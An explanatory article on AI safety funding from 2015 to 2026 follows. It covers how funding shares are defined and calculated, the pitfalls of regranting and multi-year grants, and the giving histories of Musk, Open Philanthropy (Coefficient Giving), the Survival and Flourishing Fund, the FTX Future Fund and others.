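# Who pays for AI safety: the mix of funding sources from 2015 to 2026

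## What counts as AI safety money, and how a share is worked out

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It includes theoretical work on whether advanced systems will act in line with human interests, experiments on how models behave and why, and proposals for governing the technology. Its funding comes from philanthropy (foundations and private donors), frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), governments, and universities.

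A source's share of AI safety funding is the amount it gave divided by the total from all sources. Published figures differ in the work covered and the year each grant is assigned to, and some include the same dollar twice.

### The narrow and the broad definition

The narrow definition of AI safety covers work on severe risks from advanced AI. This means alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (finding out how a model's internal computations produce its output), evaluating dangerous capabilities, and related policy work. The broad definition adds robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile input), misuse and security, fairness, and other work on making AI systems reliable.

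A grant for an audit like Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study would count under the broad definition but not the narrow one. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The harm is real, but it has little to do with catastrophe or with very capable systems.

Many researchers think the line should not exist. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, cite the 2018 study as an example of bias research and argue that a project belongs to the field whenever it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They suspect that most people in the field would agree if asked, yet many treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal topics. The boundary matters to them because it affects who counts as an expert and because funding bodies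 help to reinforce it. Their conception is wider than the broad definition and includes the energy used to train models and the use of artists' work without consent. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reaches a similar position through a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, which found a large body of concrete safety work on current systems. It argues that tying the field to existential risk excludes researchers who approach it from other directions and creates resistance among people who doubt the predictions.

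These arguments are about what the field ought to be, but there is a more practical reason to use the narrow definition when counting money. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, leaves out work on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation, on the ground that research on risks from advanced AI is more neglected and matters more in the long term. A reader who shares that concern would learn little from a total made up mostly of money for larger neighbouring fields.

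Either the narrow or the broad definition works for calculating a share, as long as the same one applies to every source. The two are easy to mix because foundations often itemise their grants, so an analyst can pick out the narrow ones, while for a state programme the analyst may have only a title containing "trustworthy AI". Combining a narrow foundation figure with a broad government figure makes the government's share too high. The choice of definition matters a great deal for academic money, which the *Overview* puts anywhere between $220,000 and $64 million a year, depending on whose research the estimate includes.

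Even a funder with a clear mission may support several causes, so its grants need sorting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, allocated $34.33 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million of it to AI, about $2.5 million to biosecurity, and the rest to other causes, including fertility and forecasting. Counting the full $34.33 million as AI funding would overstate the AI part by about 18%.

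### Funder and performer

The funder that pays for a project may be different from the performer, the organization that does the work. In 2021 Open Philanthropy made an $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. (Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025.) The $11 million counts as philanthropic money because it came from a foundation, even though a university did the work. The *Overview* says that most of the academic AI safety groups it lists are probably in the same position. Sorting money by where researchers work would therefore make universities look like large funders of the field, when many of them mainly host research that others pay for.

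For harder cases, the best guide is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the handbook that national statistical offices use to measure research spending. It counts a state's general grant to its universities as government money, even when the university decides how to spend it. Endowment income and student fees count as the university's own money. Under these rules, fairly little funding appears in the university column.

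For companies, by contrast, the manual counts money raised from investors or lenders as the company's own, so a safety team paid for with venture capital is treated as funded by the lab, not by its shareholders. Tax relief for research also counts as the company's money, partly because companies usually claim it for work they have already done.

The OECD strongly recommends collecting research figures from those who do the research, because they know whether they spent the money on research, what year they spent it, and who gave it to them. Published totals for AI safety are mostly based on lists of grants that funders have announced, which causes much of the trouble with the figures.

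### Commitment, disbursement and help in kind

A commitment is money a funder has promised, often for several years at once, and a disbursement is money it has paid out in a given year. Foreign aid statisticians have long separated the two. The OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* defines a commitment as a firm written obligation, backed by the necessary funds, which donors record in full however long the payments take. According to the OECD's *Concept of commitment in DAC statistics* (2022), totals for official aid are based mainly on disbursements and on a related measure that adjusts for the terms of loans. Analysts use commitments more for questions such as which sectors the aid supports.

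The Berkeley grant was to run for five years, but the *Overview* counts the whole $11 million in 2021. Spreading it evenly would put $2.2 million in each year. The *Overview* attributes the swings in Open Philanthropy's annual totals to large multi-year grants like this one.

The gap between pledges and payments can be much wider. In December 2025 the Associated Press (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed $25 billion through its foundation to health research and reducing the risks of AI, but had not said how fast it would make the grants. The foundation's awards that autumn totalled $40.5 million, for more than 200 nonprofits. Grants can also be approved but not yet paid. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that the grant platform Manifund updated on 1 November 2026, cites a September press report that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all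 its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. An analyst could defend any of these numbers as what the foundation "gave", and the largest is more than a hundred times the amount paid.

The *Frascati Manual* assigns a grant to the period in which the organisation doing the research spends it, rather than the period in which the funder disburses it. A cheque that arrives in December and pays salaries the following spring would count towards the next year. This is usually impractical for AI safety because it would mean going through every grantee's accounts, so the disbursement date is a workable compromise.

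In-kind support, meaning computing time, model credits or model access given instead of cash, also has to be priced. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, as Manifund records. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, but the figure depends on how the computing is priced. The OECD's aid glossary values goods and services at their cost to the donor. Its research manual, discussing laboratories that an institution occupies rent-free, suggests that statisticians may enter the user cost or the market value. For a company that sells computing hardware at a profit, cost and market value could be quite different, so the choice could shift the shares in any year with large gifts of computing. Under either method, the same gift should not be counted in both the donor's column and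 the recipient's.

### Regranting

Regranting means passing on money that came from another funder. An analyst who adds up both grants counts the money twice. The *Frascati Manual* calls this money "pass-through" funds. Under its rule, the intermediary should leave the funds out of its totals, and the body that does the research should report them and where they came from.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker for small projects, used to receive about half of its money from Open Philanthropy. To avoid counting this money twice, the *Overview* subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund from Open Philanthropy's total. This credits the fund with money that came from Open Philanthropy, but both are philanthropic, so the total for philanthropy is correct and the split between the four sources is unaffected.

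When money passes from one type of funder to another, the shares depend on which entry is removed to avoid double counting. The US National Science Foundation, a federal agency, announced a $20 million programme of AI safety grants for 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. This should be recorded as $15 million from government and $5 million from philanthropy. Removing the $5 million from the philanthropy column, as one safely can with the Long-Term Future Fund, would count it as government funding. Leaving it in both columns would count the $20 million programme as $25 million. The *Overview* lists the full $10 million for 2023 under academic research, a category that describes who mostly does the work rather than who paid for it.

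Often the overlap is only partial. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made a three-year, $25.6 million general support grant to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and recently began making grants too. By November 2026, BlueDot had given out $9.15 million, by Manifund's count. Only the part of that money that came from Coefficient is counted twice. Because BlueDot has raised $71 million in all, outsiders can't tell how much that is, and it could be anywhere from zero to $9.15 million. Manifund warns that rows in its table may overlap in this way but thinks the effect on the overall picture is small. That seems fair for now, since Manifund estimates that Coefficient alone gave about $409 million in 2025.

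When several kinds of funder pay into one fund, it can be impossible to work out each kind's share. The Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute, a state body, has over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, a private foundation. Nobody has published how much each backer gave, so an analyst has to guess at the split or count the fund as a separate category.

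### The formula, with an invented example

With these distinctions in place, the share of a source in a given year is

**share = (the source's disbursements − money it passed on from other funders) ÷ (the same quantity, summed over all sources)**

When a frontier lab or university does its own research, disbursements include its spending on staff and computing. All the amounts must be based on the same definition of AI safety, whether narrow or broad.

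Suppose a foundation promises a regrantor $10 million over five years and pays it $2 million a year. The regrantor keeps nothing and immediately passes each payment on to a university research group. The group also has a state grant of another $2 million a year. In this example, nobody else spends anything on AI safety.

The group has $4 million a year to spend. Half of it came originally from the foundation and half from the state, so each has a share of 50%. The university's share is zero, although all the work happens there.

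| How the analyst books the money | Philanthropy | Government | Philanthropy's share | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbursements, regranting removed | $2m | $2m | 50% | 50% |
| Disbursements, regranting counted twice | $4m | $2m | 67% | 33% |
| Five-year grant booked wholly in year one, regranting removed: year one | $10m | $2m | 83% | 17% |
| The same method: each of years two to five | $0 | $2m | 0% | 100% |

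Adding the foundation's $2 million to the regrantor's $2 million counts the same money twice and raises the total from $4 million to $6 million. Booking the whole grant at the start distorts the figures for any single year even more. Philanthropy appears to provide most of the funding in year one and none in year two, and total spending appears to fall from $12 million to $2 million, although the research group has had $4 million a year throughout.

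Over the full five years, though, the booking error cancels out, because philanthropy and the state each put in $10 million. The double count does not, because it gives philanthropy 67% in every year and so over the whole period. Averaging over several years is therefore a reasonable way to correct for lumpy grants, but it does not correct for regranting.

### Which records exist

Philanthropic funding is the easiest to trace. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund all publish lists of grants. American nonprofits also file public yearly tax returns that report their spending and grants, usually after a long delay. But the grant lists are incomplete, and their entries can change. Manifund notes that a $160 million grant from Coefficient, announced in July 2026, does not appear in the foundation's public database. The database's 2025 total for one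 of Coefficient's funds fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks in the autumn of 2026, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Other funders, such as the Astralis Foundation in Britain, publish no totals on their own sites.

The main record of government funding is the budget. The OECD compiles its statistics on public research money from the budgets of central and regional governments, and of local governments where the sums are significant. A budget shows what a government planned to spend, and it may miss real costs, such as a building or a computer that another agency provides free of charge.

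University funding is harder to identify. At the top level, the *Frascati Manual* sorts research into six fields, from the natural sciences to the humanities and the arts, so a professor's time on AI safety is counted under a much broader heading. Frontier labs publish no safety budgets, so estimates of their safety spending start from the size of their safety teams and the cost of each employee. This makes the company figure the least certain of the four.

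## Foundations and private donors, 2015 to 2022

Before 2023, most publicly traceable AI safety funding came from a few wealthy people who had made their fortunes in technology companies or, later in the period, in cryptocurrency.

### Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute

The first open competition for AI safety grants grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, organised the conference. Elon Musk attended and then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, announced the gift on 15 January.

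Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, and on 1 July the institute named 37 winners. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford for an AI policy centre run jointly with Cambridge. The other 36 averaged about $145,000. Stuart Russell at Berkeley received $342,727 to study how machines could learn human values, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit working on the theory of alignment, received $250,000. Four grants, on autonomous weapons, the financial system, the future of work and the economics of AI, arguably fall outside the narrow definition. They add up to about $480,000, or 7% of the total.

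Musk's money covered only part of the round. He had capped his share at $6 million and required the institute to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years. A two-year project would leave third-year money that no later project could use. Open Philanthropy reviewed the applications with the help of Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a founder of Anthropic, and concluded that the institute would have to turn down promising proposals. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which paid for more projects and made it easier to fund shorter ones.

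Open Philanthropy also criticized the institute for telling finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which it thought might have helped drive away some strong applicants and leave deep learning under-represented. Five of the 32 research project grants clustered around that number, between $98,000 and $101,000.

Published totals for the round differ. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) gives about $7 million over up to three years. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million on one page, but the recommended grants listed on another add up to $6.7 million. The institute's archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Some grants may have changed between the panel's recommendation and the final contract, and the differences are too small to matter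 for most purposes.

The difference between awards and payments is much larger. The institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, according to its annual report, and 89% of that, about $2.6 million, went to research grants, mostly as first instalments. But *Future Of Life Institute*, a page where the news organisation ProPublica reproduces the nonprofit's tax filings, lists total expenses of only $1.7 million for the same year. The likely reason is that some grants were paid through a donor-advised fund, an account that another charity holds and pays from on a donor's advice, and so don't appear in the institute's filings. The institute thanked the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing such a fund.

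A second round in 2018 focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million and the institute awarded $2 million. This money also came from Musk's original gift (Future of Life Institute, 2018), so the two rounds account for about $8 million of his $10 million. In both years the institute awarded less than a tenth of what applicants requested.

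### Open Philanthropy's first large grants

Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger funder than Musk's programme. In 2016 it committed about $5.6 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. In March 2017 it committed $30 million over three years, at $10 million a year, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory a little over a year old.

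The OpenAI grant was unusual because Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a closer relationship with the laboratory and influence over its approach to safety, rather than from the research itself. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The case for the grant was therefore partly about governance, and the value of a board seat is hard to estimate.

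The two organisations also seem to have recorded the grant differently. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists it as a single entry of $30 million in 2017. OpenAI had total assets of $10.5 million at the end of that year, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. If it had recorded the whole pledge at the start, those assets would have included the $20 million still to come, so it seems to have recorded the money as it arrived. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied about 30% of the $33.2 million that OpenAI received in contributions in 2017 and about 20% of the $49.9 million in 2018.

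### OpenAI's nonprofit years

OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018, almost all of it from donations. Counting all of this as AI safety funding would make OpenAI by far the largest safety organisation in the world at the time, but counting none of it would leave out some of the field's best-known early work, including experiments in which people trained a system by choosing between examples of its behaviour.

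Only part of OpenAI's spending should count as AI safety funding. OpenAI described its whole mission as making sure that advanced AI would benefit humanity, but most of its projects aimed to make AI more capable. One of the largest trained a team of programs to play the video game Dota 2. Under the narrow definition, only the safety team's spending should count, and OpenAI didn't publish that figure. If it was between a tenth and a quarter of the 2018 budget, it was about $5 million to $13 million.

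Dividing the budget by headcount would not reliably show how much OpenAI spent on safety either. Salaries made up about half of its expenses in 2017 but only about a quarter in 2018, when total spending nearly doubled and salary spending fell slightly. Computing was probably a large part of the increase. If the safety researchers used less computing than their colleagues, their share of the staff would overstate their share of the spending.

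A workable compromise for 2017 and 2018 is to count only Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year from OpenAI's accounts. The amount is on record, the donor gave it for safety reasons, and for 2018 it falls within the range above. It is only a stand-in, because the grant was general support and paid for the same mix of work as other donations. Adding an estimate of the safety team's cost would count some of the same dollars twice.

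This approach stops working in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million that year, even though it took in $33.6 million in contributions, and related organisations began to provide much of the senior staff's pay. From then on, OpenAI's safety spending counts as company funding, and the nonprofit's tax filings give little idea of its size.

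### How an annual total comes together

To produce an annual figure for a foundation, an analyst usually downloads its list of grants, keeps those on AI safety, removes grants to other grantmakers included in the same total, and adds up the rest by year of award. Totals by year of payment are harder to produce from these lists. For example, the record in Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* gives the recipient, award date (August 2015), amount ($1,186,000) and purpose, but no payment schedule. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy lists the same money as its own grant, and the Future of Life Institute passed it on to researchers.

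Adding up such records by award date shows commitments over time, and a few large grants dominate the totals. According to the January 2025 overview, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average was $1.67 million.

The table shows both methods for just four Open Philanthropy grants: the 2015 top-up, the two grants to the Berkeley centre (2016 and 2021), and the grant to OpenAI. The second method divides each multi-year grant equally over its term, starting in the year it was awarded.

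| Year | Counted in the year of award | Spread over the term |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| 2016 | $5.6m | $1.1m |
| 2017 | $30.0m | $11.1m |
| 2018 | $0 | $11.1m |
| 2019 | $0 | $11.1m |
| 2020 | $0 | $1.1m |
| 2021 | $11.0m | $2.2m |
| 2022 | $0 | $2.2m |

Under the first method, funding collapses after 2017 and recovers in 2021. Under the second, OpenAI receives steady support for three years, and a Berkeley centre is funded by this source without a break. The centre's $11 million grant in 2021 renewed its first five-year grant, which was running out, at about twice the old rate. The first method makes this renewal look like a burst of new money.

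The spread figures also have a weakness, because they assume that each grant is divided evenly across its years. Foundations often pay more at the start, and a new centre may take a year or two to hire enough people to spend its budget. The spread figures are still the better guide to what researchers had available in a given year, while award dates are better for studying when funders changed their minds. The two totals also cover different money, because spreading puts $6.6 million of the 2021 grant in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

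### Two smaller funds

Large foundations find it expensive to assess small requests, such as $20,000 to spend six months learning the field. The Long-Term Future Fund took on these smaller grants. It began in 2017 as one of four funds for supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy, chose the first grants alone, and a committee took over in 2018. The fund's median AI safety grant has been about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's.

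Only about half of the fund's grants by value have gone to AI safety, so the rest must be left out of its total, as with any other mixed fund. The share to subtract to avoid counting Open Philanthropy's money twice also changes from year to year. In 2022 about 40% of the fund's income came from Open Philanthropy, about 50% from individual donors, and the rest from other institutions, so the rule of thumb that Open Philanthropy supplies half would subtract too much.

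The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, became rich as a co-founder of Skype and then invested in young technology companies, including DeepMind. Fortune (2020) traced his worry about superhuman AI to his investment in DeepMind. He had also helped found the Future of Life Institute and CSER, and he paid for the Puerto Rico conference himself.

Tallinn chooses grantees with the help of several recommenders, whom the fund appoints for each round. They read the applications and, for every applicant, estimate how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. A program then gives each recommender a simulated budget and spends it in small slices. Each slice goes to the applicant for whom that recommender values the next dollars most, given what the others have already allocated. The recommenders look at the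 result, argue about it and revise their estimates. Tallinn and any other donors in the round go through a similar exercise to decide how much of their money should follow each recommender's judgement, and they make the final decision.

An organisation can therefore do well with one enthusiastic recommender, even if the others are lukewarm, whereas a committee that needed a majority might reject it. The fund publishes recommendations, but the donors make the payments, so adding Tallinn's personal giving to the fund's total counts a lot of money twice.

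According to the January 2025 overview, the fund had directed about $53 million to AI safety, including about $30 million in 2023. That leaves at most about $23 million for its first four years, much less than Open Philanthropy gave in the same period.

### Cryptocurrency gifts in 2021

In 2021 rising cryptocurrency prices led to several very large gifts. MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and about $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The anonymous donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and left the remaining $5.6 million for 2025. Because this schedule is public, the gift can be divided by year without guesswork. Assigning all $15.6 million to 2021 would count more than six times what MIRI could spend from the gift that year.

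Buterin's other gift was much larger. He gave the Future of Life Institute a huge quantity of the memecoin Shiba Inu, and the institute reported $670.5 million in contributions on its tax filing for 2021, nearly all of it from him. That is about twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety from its founding to 2024.

The institute could not turn the tokens into that much cash. ProPublica lists losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022, together almost a third of the contributions the institute had recorded.

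The Future of Life Institute used part of the money for a $25 million multi-year grant programme on existential risks, meaning events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The programme included AI safety fellowships but also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute's expenses jumped to $379.0 million, though its payroll was only about $2 million. The institute's *Finances* describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment that still pays for its work, yet the nonprofit that files the tax returns had net assets of only $11.6 million at the end of 2022. The most plausible explanation is that the nonprofit moved most of the money to an affiliated body rather than granting it to researchers. Such a transfer is not spending on AI safety, so the money counts only in the year it leaves the endowment to pay for AI safety work.

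The $670.5 million gift in 2021 could distort a funding total more than any other gift in this period, because including it would make every other funder look negligible. The January 2025 overview sensibly leaves it off its 2021 chart, but a reader who sees only the chart will not know that the field's largest gift is missing.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he ran. It gave money quickly, often to small or new projects. Its largest AI grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to the mathematician Lionel Levine at Cornell for work on alignment theory. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed.

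The January 2025 overview puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $20 million from February to June and about $32 million from February to 1 August. For both figures to be right, the fund would have had to grant about $12 million in July alone, compared with $20 million in the previous five months. That is possible for a fund that was still growing, but it is just as likely that the figures come from different lists or use different definitions of AI safety, so the $32 million is better treated as an upper estimate.

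Both figures are also based on announced grants. Some recipients were still waiting for their money when FTX collapsed, and outsiders can see what the fund announced far more easily than what it paid. The $32 million could therefore overstate what the fund paid, even if every listed grant was real.

The overview stops counting at the start of August because many recipients of later grants had to return them, but earlier grants could also be challenged. American bankruptcy law lets the administrators of a failed company challenge some payments made in the 90 days before the filing. They can also challenge transfers made up to two years before it if the company received nothing of comparable value in return, a description that fits charitable grants well. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities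 that hosted several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Only part of the Effective Ventures sum was related to AI.

A database could record the Alignment Research Center's FTX grant as $1.25 million, the amount announced and paid, or as zero, because the center returned the money. Zero is the right figure for calculating philanthropy's share, and it should be recorded under 2022, because subtracting the money in the year of repayment would understate giving in that later year. Grantees that had already spent their FTX grants had to find the repayment elsewhere, usually from other donors, who then paid for work that FTX had started funding.

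## Foundations and private donors, 2023 to 2026

Philanthropic funding for AI safety grew quickly after 2023, and most of the new money came from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's bulletin, first published in mid-2026 on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum, is the fullest survey of the funders. It draws on grant lists, job adverts, blog posts and private messages, and Manifund cautions that many of the numbers are best guesses.

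The table gives the 2025 figures from the November 2026 edition and the 2026 forecasts from both editions. For 2025, the first edition listed $400 million for Coefficient and $10 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, first edition | 2026, November edition | Basis of the 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | $1bn | Forecast by one of its staff |
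| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | $200m | First a half-year rise doubled, then a target in hiring materials |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | $64m | First the middle of its planned range, then the results of its main round |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | $100m | The most it plans to give |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | none | $40m | Private communication |
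| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | $20m | The survey's own estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | $45m | Organisers' expectations for its first round |

Including a few smaller funders, the 2025 column totals about $566 million, 72% of it from Coefficient. The November rows for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI. Most of the 2026 total is still a forecast.

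### How much Coefficient Giving grew

The January 2025 overview counted about $46 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy for 2023 and $63.6 million for 2024. Manifund's $409 million for 2025 comes from a different count, so the apparent sixfold rise from 2024 may partly reflect the change in counting.

The foundation has since published its own consistent series, so readers can separate growth from changes in counting. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations).

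| Step | From | To | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the overview's 2024 count with Coefficient's own | $63.6m | $168m | 2.6 |
| Move from 2024 to 2025 in Coefficient's own series | $168m | $351m | 2.1 |
| Replace Coefficient's 2025 figure with Manifund's | $351m | $409m | 1.2 |
| All three steps | $63.6m | $409m | 6.4 |

The second step is growth and accounts for $183 million of the $346 million increase. The other two steps reflect wider or more complete counting.

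In the third step, Manifund adds $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund, both listed in Coefficient's public database. Manifund counts all of the GCR fund's money, including support for work that is not specifically about AI.

The $104 million gap in the 2024 figures probably has several causes. One is that some AI grants are filed under other categories. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave ERA about $2.3 million for two fellowship programmes on AI risk and a conference on AI governance, but filed the grant under capacity building for catastrophic risks, according to the copy of the record in Longterm Wiki's *ERA*. Anyone who filtered the database by its AI label would have missed it. Another cause is that the overview dates from January 2025, and Coefficient often publishes grants months after making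 them. A third is that Coefficient never lists some grants. No public record shows how much of the gap each cause explains.

Governance grants probably explain less of the gap than one might expect, because Open Philanthropy already filed many of them under its AI label. A run of 23 grants from early 2025 under that label, all with listed amounts, adds up to $27.0 million. Sorting them by title gives this split:

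| Type of work | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and policy | $13.2m | 49% |
| Research on AI trends | $7.7m | 29% |
| Technical research and evaluation | $4.5m | 17% |
| Training and fieldbuilding | $1.6m | 6% |

The narrow definition includes policy work, so it covers all of these grants except two, worth $2.9 million, for advocacy on catastrophic risks in general. Without those two, the total is $24.1 million under both the narrow and broad definitions, because none of the 23 grants is for fairness or everyday reliability. Counting only technical research would cut the total by more than four-fifths.

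These grants make up about 7% of Coefficient's 2025 total, and the year's mix was probably more technical. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety group (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Open Philanthropy also expected to spend about $40 million in five months on a single request for technical proposals, announced in *A Call for AI Safety Research*.

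A narrow count for 2025 should therefore fall between $324 million and $409 million, plus any unlisted grants. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is a good single estimate, though its description doesn't mention policy grants, and the true total is higher if it excludes them. Coefficient has published no matching figure for 2023. If the overview missed the same proportion of grants in 2023 as in 2024, the 2023 total would be about $120 million rather than $46 million, but this is a guess.

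### What the 2026 billion contains

Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. The survey uses an earlier forecast by Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he expected about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone and more from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient advises. It is unclear whether Coefficient's later figure includes those donors. If it does, some of their money may also appear in other rows of the survey.

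Much of the billion will pay for work after 2026. Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. The two grants together add at least $138 million to the 2026 total but provide about $58 million a year. Coefficient also committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

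The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. It says it increased its funding mainly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner and because it wants organisations to be ready for new donors. It has also simplified approvals, so a typical grant needs sign-off from only one person besides the investigator.

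Whether staff shortages limit spending is disputed. Muehlhauser argued that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million to grantees in the first year, and that money often goes unspent when Coefficient fails to hire one. A commenter who had assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund replied that its temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that such organisations may want to diversify their donors, fall below Coefficient's bar for further money, or be waiting for a review. His team also spends much of its time looking for founders to start new organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications. If he is right, Coefficient could increase its grant totals quickly by renewing large grants, but funding new projects would still depend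 on hiring.

### Longview, Macroscopic and the Tactical Opportunities Fund

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, who then make the grants themselves. The survey's compiler extrapolated the $350 million figure for 2026 from the running totals for AI on Longview's website, which were $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. Doubling the $177 million difference gives roughly $350 million for the full year.

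This method assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, which is risky when a few donors can give most of the money. The starting point of $89 million also looks too low. Longview directed over $60 million to AI in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so those two years could account for nearly all of the total, leaving almost nothing for 2018 to 2023. The website may have been out of date, so part of the apparent rise in 2026 may be older giving.

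The November edition instead uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. A target is also weak evidence, and if the half-year rise was real, Longview had nearly reached that target by June. Longview now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. It plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, a total that covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare and democracy.

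The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023, and it has about one full-time employee. The first edition's figure of $10 million for 2025 is the $30 million the fund had raised, divided evenly over three years. The later figure of $15 million comes from a Manifund database that itemises only 9% of the fund's estimated giving.

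### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes far more detail. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in its 2025 round, and the analysis that put about $29 million of the $34.33 million under AI also gave a range for each cause:

| Cause | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Share (best guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2m | $29.4m | $30.6m | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.3m | $2.6m | $2.9m | 7% |
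| Other catastrophic risks | $0.03m | $0.16m | $0.29m | under 1% |
| Everything else | $1.3m | $2.1m | $2.9m | 6% |

The analyst looked at the websites of 89 organisations and assigned each one or two causes, based only on its work in the past two years. The lowest figure for AI counts grants to organisations that the analyst felt confident work mainly on AI. The highest adds the full grant of every organisation with AI as one of two causes, and the best guess is halfway between them. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on both AI and biosecurity and received $565,000. A grant like this would count in full towards the highest figures for both causes and be left out of the lowest figures.

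AI's share of the round was between 82% and 89%, so misclassifying a few organisations would not change the overall finding. However, the method can't show what each grant paid for, and it counts AI work of every kind. The round included $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell, which may not meet the narrow definition. Such grants probably make little difference to the total, because the recommenders on a special fairness track allocated only $1.8 million, some of it to governance groups.

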